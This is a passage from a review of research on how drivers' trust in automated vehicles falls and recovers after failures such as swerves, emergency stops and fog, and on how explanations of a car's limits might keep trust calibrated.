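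He may also miss the evidence because he overtakes or turns off soon after the stop and never sees that car again. If he keeps a long gap, he learns little from the car's smooth driving about whether it would be safe to follow closely. But if he blames automated cars in general, every automated car he meets gives him another chance to change his mind.

*Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers* models this driver's trust differently from the equation above. The vehicle's performance score, from 0 to 1, depends on how closely its planned acceleration matches what the driver behind would predict. If the score is at least 0.8, his trust rises by a tenth of the score. If it is lower, his trust falls by a tenth of the difference between the score and 1.

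With these rules, each step with a score of 0.9 adds 0.09 to trust, and each step with a score of 0.7 subtracts only 0.03. Ordinary good driving therefore raises trust more than a moderate lapse lowers it, which is the reverse of a negativity bias. Even the worst possible step lowers trust by only 0.1, which a single perfect step restores.

Trust in this model also keeps rising for as long as the vehicle is predictable, so the model cannot represent trust that matches the vehicle's capability. In one simulated trip, trust rose to 53 from a far lower level. The researchers took the slow rate of change and the threshold of 0.8 from earlier work and did not measure any driver's trust. The simulated driver's choice of distance did not depend on trust, so the model provides no evidence about headway.

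*Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (Li, Yu and Lu, 2026) uses the one-line equation to model trust in a truck platoon, where a person drives the leading truck and an automated truck follows. At each step, the driver's trust moves a fifth of the way towards her latest impression of the automated truck, whether that impression is good or bad. Her impression is worse the further the gap between the trucks is from the distance she expects, in either direction.

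The automated truck also scores how reliably she drives, and drops back when the score falls. In one simulation, she drives badly for half a second, and the gap grows from about 28 to 37 m. She finds this too cautious and trusts the truck less. By assumption, lower trust makes her drive worse, which lowers her score further. Once she drives normally again, her trust and her score both recover. The gradual recovery follows from the model's equation, so it is not evidence about real drivers. The researchers left asymmetric recovery for future work.

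## How far does trust recover after failures in automated driving?

In most experiments with real people, average trust dropped straight after a failure and returned to its earlier level within minutes, in contrast to the slow recovery described in the survey. But most of the failures were mild, and people did not always go back to behaving as they had before.

### Swerves, emergency stops and sudden fog

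After their drives in sunshine and heavy rain, the 40 participants in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator study made a third motorway drive, in which the automation failed twice. Each time, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Half the participants experienced the failures early in the drive and half late. The researchers asked them over an intercom how much they trusted the system at that moment, including 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve.

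Trust fell by an average of 31 percent after an early failure and 35 percent after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ebinger and colleagues tracked recovery in the 20 people who had experienced the early failure. Ten seconds after the second swerve, trust was higher than at the previous rating, and it kept rising over the next two ratings. The researchers concluded that trust recovered fully in the roughly ten minutes left of the drive.

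Surprisingly, the second swerve did not lower trust again. Participants may have learned from the first one that the car would return to its lane by itself.

Two German simulator experiments published in 2020 used an emergency stop as the failure. A Level 3 car overtook slower traffic on a motorway while the participant played a game on a tablet. About halfway through, the car sounded an alarm, slowed down and stopped on the hard shoulder. Later it drove normally again. Participants filled in a short trust questionnaire after each overtaking manoeuvre.

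Sixteen people in the first experiment experienced the stop. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. The questionnaire may have caused part of the dip, because the researchers asked extra questions at that point and trust also fell slightly among the 15 people whose car had not failed.

This second group is also useful because people's trust in an unfamiliar car usually grows during the first drives. Trust that has returned to its old level may therefore still be lower than it would have been without the failure. In the first German experiment, the two groups' trust did not differ significantly after the last manoeuvre. Ebinger and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their "full recovery" means only a return to the starting level.

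Jieun Lee, Abe and colleagues (2021), in *Developing human-machine trust*, compared two kinds of failure in Level 2 automation. Some of their 56 drivers ran into sudden fog, a known limit of the system, while the others experienced a malfunction on a curve. In both cases, the system gave five seconds' notice and then stopped driving. According to the fuller account in Jieun Lee's thesis, average trust fell from about 65 to 61.5 on a 100-point scale, then rose to 67.8 after one more drive without problems. Only the rise was statistically significant.

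The table summarises these results. In the second German experiment, some participants had received an explanation of possible malfunctions in advance.

| Experiment | Failure | People | Average fall in trust | Return to the earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebinger and colleagues | Two swerves | 20 | 31 percent | During the same drive |
| First German experiment | Emergency stop | 16 | 0.63 points out of 7 | After the next manoeuvre |
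| Second German experiment, no explanation | Emergency stop | 11 | 0.47 points out of 7 | After two manoeuvres |
| Second German experiment, explanation in advance | Emergency stop | 12 | 0.08 points out of 7 | After the next manoeuvre |
| Jieun Lee and colleagues | Fog or malfunction | 56 | 3.6 points out of 100 | After the next drive |

Individual drivers varied widely around these averages. In Jieun Lee's experiment, 32 drivers lost trust after the failure and regained some after the next drive, while four lost trust and did not regain any. The other 20 trusted the car more after it failed. Everyone had read beforehand that the automation would sometimes stop driving, so some may have been reassured that the car warned them and that they coped. The survey's claim that recovery is uneven therefore has good support, at least in the sense that people differ.

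### Is recovery slower than the fall?

In Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, trust fell between one rating and the next but took several ratings to rise again. This matches the survey's claim, although slow recovery alone does not prove asymmetry.

The first German experiment is harder to reconcile with slow recovery, because a single good manoeuvre restored all the trust lost after the emergency stop. Even a model in which trust rises and falls at the same rate would predict only partial recovery after one manoeuvre, unless trust depends almost entirely on the latest event. Participants may have treated the stop as an exception, or as proof that the car could handle its own faults safely.

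In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of a Level 3 car meeting hazards such as a broken-down truck. Half the students first saw ten videos in which the car failed every time, and the other half saw ten in which it always succeeded. Everyone then watched 20 more, in which the car succeeded about 95, 80 or 70 percent of the time, and rated their trust after each one. They came back on other days to see the other two success rates.

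Ayoub and colleagues reported that trust took about four videos to adjust after the run of failures but about two after the run of successes. They took this as a sign that trust recovers slowly. However, they seem to have judged the timing from a graph in which most points were averages of five neighbouring videos, so a difference of two videos is weak evidence of slow recovery.

The change in trust after the next video is more informative. In the sessions with the 70 percent reliable car, trust rose from 1.56 to 3.30 out of 7 among students who had seen only failures, and fell from 5.45 to 4.33 among those who had seen only successes. At first sight, trust rose more easily than it fell.

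But the next video was more likely to show a success. About 70 percent of the students used to failures should have seen a success, and about 30 percent of those used to successes should have seen a failure. If only the surprised students changed their ratings, an unexpected success raised trust by 1.74 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.5 points and an unexpected failure lowered it by 1.12 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.7 points.

This estimate suggests asymmetry, but it is rough. With 21 students in each group, the share who saw a failure next could easily have been well above or below 30 percent. In one failure, the car crashed into the truck in fog, which is probably more memorable than a safe lane change. Several questions were also about the situation in the video, so the ratings may have depended more on the most recent event than a user's general trust in her own car would.

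Repeated interruptions may affect trust for longer than a single one. In the first German experiment, the car also twice asked its user to take over. Trust dipped after the first request and soon recovered. After the second, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12 among people whose car had not malfunctioned, and it was 5.02 at the end of the experiment, even though the automation had driven again in between. Trust might have recovered later, but the evidence for quick recovery comes mainly from harmless failures that happened once or twice.

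### Do people behave as if their trust had recovered?

Ebinger and colleagues' participants looked at the road more after the first swerve, then went back to watching videos. Their monitoring fell as quickly as it had risen, but their trust took longer to recover than to fall. The researchers could not tell whether behaviour recovered faster than trust, because they averaged monitoring over whole minutes, which is too coarse to show exactly when people looked away from the road.

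Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, found that behaviour changed but average trust ratings did not. They recruited 38 people, and 37 completed the study. Participants did a word-search puzzle while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a British motorway. On one drive, the screens failed to show the turn signals as the car overtook. On another, a message on the central screen addressed the participant by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data. A third drive had no failure. The car drove equally well each time.

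Nobody took over on the drive without a failure. Six people took over after the turn signals failed and nine after the ransom demand, a difference that could be due to chance. Significantly fewer people went back to their puzzle after the ransom demand (24) than after the turn-signal failure (32). Yet average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three drives.

The timing of the questionnaire may explain this. The failure happened about four or ten minutes into a 12-minute drive, and participants rated their trust after the drive. Their trust could have dropped and recovered by then. The puzzle is also an imperfect measure of trust, because someone who stops to read a distracting ransom note may still trust the car to stay on the road.

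Takeovers are also an ambiguous measure of trust. Only one of the six people who took over after the turn-signal failure said they had noticed the failure. The others may have disliked the overtaking manoeuvre itself. But people who took over did report lower trust than people who did not.

Taking over from the automation can be more dangerous than the failure itself. One participant took control of a car that was driving normally and crashed four seconds after the ransom demand appeared.

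In Ayoub and colleagues' experiment, students' early experience with the car seemed to affect their takeover decisions for longer than it affected their trust ratings. Each video paused before the car reacted to the hazard, and students decided whether they would take over. They could change their decision after seeing what the car did. Their trust ratings soon came to depend on how reliable the car was, but their decisions depended more on whether they had begun with ten failures or ten successes. The car's reliability had no detectable effect on those decisions.

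If real drivers behave the same way, a user might give her car a good rating a week after a failure and still take over at every junction. But the students had no car to control, and the researchers scored their first decisions by whether they correctly predicted what the car would do. The failures happened only in bad weather, so a student could score well by noticing fog or snow, however much she trusted the car.

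In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues used the position of drivers' hands as a sign of trust. Twenty-five people went through eight near misses in a simulator. Some had received instructions for Level 2 automation and others for Level 3, but the car behaved the same way for both groups. The Level 2 group kept their hands higher on the wheel, which the researchers interpreted as lower trust, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

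A simpler explanation is that the Level 2 group had been told to keep their hands on the wheel. Hand position was also unrelated to nearly all the trust ratings, and in the Level 3 group, people with their hands higher on the wheel reported less distrust. The experiment shows that instructions can produce behaviour that looks like distrust, though it did not measure recovery.

Trust and reliance therefore do not always recover together. They recovered roughly together after the swerves, but not after the ransom demand or the videos of failures. Monitoring, taking over and returning to another task may also recover at different speeds, but none of these experiments tracked all three alongside trust ratings after the same failure.

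### When full recovery is a mistake

Ebinger and colleagues took the changes in trust after the swerves as a sign of high temporal specificity, because trust fell when the automation failed and rose when it worked again. They were concerned that drivers miss the benefits of automation while their trust recovers.

But the car had twice swerved into the next lane for 20 seconds and nobody had repaired it, so it was still dangerous. If the fault occurs at random, on average twice every 15 minutes, the chance of ten minutes without a swerve is about 26 percent. Ten quiet minutes would therefore be common even if the fault had not changed. A user who trusts the car as much as she did before the swerves, and goes back to watching videos, has regained her trust too soon.

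For the same reason, a fast recovery of trust after the German emergency stop is easier to defend. The car detected a problem and stopped safely, so a user could reasonably conclude that it was less reliable than she had thought but that its failures were less dangerous.

If nobody has fixed the fault that caused a failure, trust should stay lower in the situations where that fault appears. Studies of recovery, however, often treat the earlier level of trust as the right one to return to.

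### Why recovery may look easier in a simulator

All these experiments used simulators or videos, so nobody could get hurt. If a real car swerves towards a lorry at 130 km/h, its user may remember the fear for years. Some participants in simulators risk losing something, such as a prize, but that is a weak substitute for physical danger.

Most of the failures were also mild. The screen failures in Payre and colleagues' experiment did not affect the driving, and the German car stopped safely. The driving experiments therefore provide little evidence about trust after the automation causes a crash or near miss.

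The sessions were short, which could make recovery look easier or harder than it is. An hour-long study cannot detect fear that returns when the user next drives past the place where the car failed, but it also leaves out the hundreds of uneventful drives that might rebuild an owner's trust.

Most participants were new to automated driving. Newcomers' trust usually rises, and this helped return participants' trust to its earlier level after a failure. The trust of someone who has owned her car for two years is no longer rising in this way, so any recovery has to come from what she learns after the failure.

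Perhaps the most important difference is that participants usually kept using the automation. In Jieun Lee's experiment, the researchers encouraged drivers to switch it on at the start of each drive, and nobody tried to switch it off. The drivers therefore kept seeing it drive well, which a distrustful owner doesn't see when she drives manually.

Ebinger and colleagues told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation. This was a sensible way to keep the drives separate, but it may also have helped trust recover by encouraging people to start the third drive with fresh trust. In contrast, car owners usually have to keep using the same software after a failure such as braking for a shadow.

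The timing of ratings can also distort comparisons. Ebinger and colleagues described two earlier studies that disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more. In one, people rated their trust only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in their minds. The other added up ratings from the whole session, which included the long recovery after an early failure but cut off the recovery after a late one. Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing trust immediately before and after each failure, and found that the timing of the failure had no significant effect.

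A study of real owners could settle much of this. Researchers could record how often people use driver assistance in the months before and after it brakes for no reason, and regularly ask them how much they trust it. Comparing them with owners of the same model whose cars had not braked needlessly would show how trust and use change without such a failure. None of the experiments described here did this, and none measured how trust recovers in a driver following the failing car.

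### Rebuilding the right amount of trust

To achieve appropriate trust, Lee and See recommend that designers show users how the automation has performed (performance), help them understand how it works (process), and explain what it is for and where it is meant to operate (purpose).

#### A record of good drives

In every experiment that measured recovery, trust rose again as people saw the automation work. General information about automated cars seems to be a poor substitute for seeing how a particular car drives.

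In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people recordings of two real automated rides. In one, the car drove smoothly. In the other, it could not get through roadworks, the remote support team gave it incorrect guidance, and the passenger got no clear explanation. Beforehand, some participants learned that automated cars have more accidents per mile than human drivers, others learned that automated cars could save lives, and a third group received no information about risk.

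This information strongly affected trust before the rides but made no significant difference afterwards. Average trust was between 3.2 and 3.5 out of 7 after the faulty ride and between 5.1 and 5.4 after the smooth one, whatever people had learned beforehand. These results suggest that a manufacturer cannot make up for bad driving with reassuring statistics, although the experiment did not measure whether trust recovered.

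A record of a car's performance is useful only if it covers the situations in which the car might fail. If a car has braked for shadows, for example, its display could show how often it has recently passed under bridges in bright sun and how often it braked there. The user could then trust the car more as that record improved.

#### Explaining limits and causes

The second German experiment gives the clearest sign that an explanation can protect trust. It divided 47 participants into four groups, with or without a malfunction and with or without an explanation beforehand. The explanation was that large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could reflect light and confuse the sensors. Participants who received it also learned how the emergency stop worked and experienced one.

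After the malfunction, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people who had not been told about possible malfunctions, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who had. This information did not significantly lower trust before the drive. A manufacturer may therefore be able to be honest about a car's limits without losing people's trust.

A comparison with the first experiment suggests that the explanation helped protect trust, not just the practice. Participants in that experiment had also experienced a malfunction in practice, but they hadn't learned its cause, and their trust still dropped by 0.63 points when it happened again. The evidence is weak because the two experiments involved different people and the groups in the second had only 11 to 13 members each.

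Jieun Lee's experiment provides weaker support. One group of drivers read a general description of the automation, and the other read a more detailed one, which said that heavy fog, heavy rain or a broken sensor could make it stop. After the failure, trust fell by about 5 points in the first group and about 2 points in the second, but the type of description had no significant effect on trust. The two groups also knew much the same thing, since everyone had read that the automation would sometimes stop and that they would then have to drive.

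Jieun Lee and colleagues suggested that the detailed description changed what drivers based their trust on. After the final drive, dependability was still the best predictor of trust in both groups, but the second-best was predictability among drivers given the detailed description and faith among the others. Plausibly, people who know why a system fails rely more on being able to predict it.

However, the figures in the thesis do not support this well. Taken alone, predictability accounted for 69 percent of the variation in trust among drivers with the detailed description and 76 percent among the others. It came second in the detailed group because of what it added to dependability, which is a less stable result in groups of 28. (The thesis also prints the same question for dependability and faith, presumably by mistake.)

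An explanation should also affect what users do. In a Japanese experiment published in 2026, 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation supervised it on a 15-minute motorway drive. Before the drive, each person received either minimal instructions, an explanation of what the system could do and how it worked, or an explanation of its limits. Trust rose in all three groups, and the rise did not differ significantly between them.

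In a critical situation, people who had learned about the system's abilities took over faster than people who had learned about its limits, the group the researchers had expected to be fastest. They also paid more attention to the car's display. They were not significantly faster than people with minimal instructions, so this doesn't prove that the explanation helped. But it suggests that a list of limits may not be enough to keep people ready to act.

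In the same experiment, the people whose trust grew most also reported more mind-wandering. A design that restores trust quickly could therefore make users less attentive. The German researchers did not measure whether their explanation made people watch the road more carefully near white lorries. If it only made them calmer about malfunctions, it did not make them safer, even though it protected their trust.

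The timing of an explanation may also matter. According to research that Jieun Lee reviewed, explaining automation before a failure leads to more trust than explaining it afterwards. But a fault that nobody has foreseen can't be explained in advance. Once engineers have found the cause, the most useful information for the user is where the fault could happen again and whether an update has fixed it.

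#### Making the purpose clear

None of these experiments tested whether information about purpose helps trust to recover. Lee and See's framework suggests that it could, by helping users judge where a failure should reduce their trust. If a driver's automated car fails on a narrow village street, and she knows that the automation was designed only for motorways, she can stop using it in villages and still trust it on motorways. Without that information, she may stop using it everywhere or keep using it on roads it was not designed for.

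A statement of intended use is most helpful when it is specific enough for a user to know when to take over, as in "for motorways with clear lane markings, at up to 130 km/h" rather than "designed for your comfort and safety". A manufacturer should not use such a statement as an excuse if the car swerves on the kind of motorway it was built for, because its purpose does not explain that failure.

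The ransom demand in Payre and colleagues' experiment raises a different question about purpose, because the user may wonder whether a criminal now controls her car. Even so, 73 percent of participants left the automation on. The researchers took this as a sign that people distinguish between a car's connection to the outside world and its ability to drive, though some participants may have been busy with the message. To judge whether the attacker's intentions put her in danger, the user first needs to know whether the hacked screen can affect the steering and brakes, which is information about process.

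#### A friendly voice

After a failure such as a needless stop, a car could also try to win back its user's trust by apologising aloud, asking how she is and chatting with her until she feels at ease. Avetisyan and colleagues' results suggest that this could work. In their analysis, positive feelings such as confidence, security and happiness accounted for 47 percent of the effect of the car's driving on trust. Lower anxiety accounted for about 18 percent when they analysed it separately.

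These figures probably overstate the role of emotion, because participants rated their feelings and their trust at the same time, and feeling "confident" and "secure" in a car is close to trusting it. But if feelings do influence trust, a conversation could restore trust before the driving improves.

Lee and See warned designers to be careful about giving automation human characteristics, including speech that makes it seem like a conversation partner. A voice that soothes users after every needless stop could leave them trusting a faulty car too much. It could instead help them by explaining that the car had mistaken a bridge's shadow for an obstacle, that the fault remained, and that they should be ready to press the accelerator at the next bridge. Designers could check which effect a voice has by comparing users' trust near bridges with their trust on open road. If the voice helps calibration,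 trust should recover on open road but stay lower near bridges until someone fixes the software.
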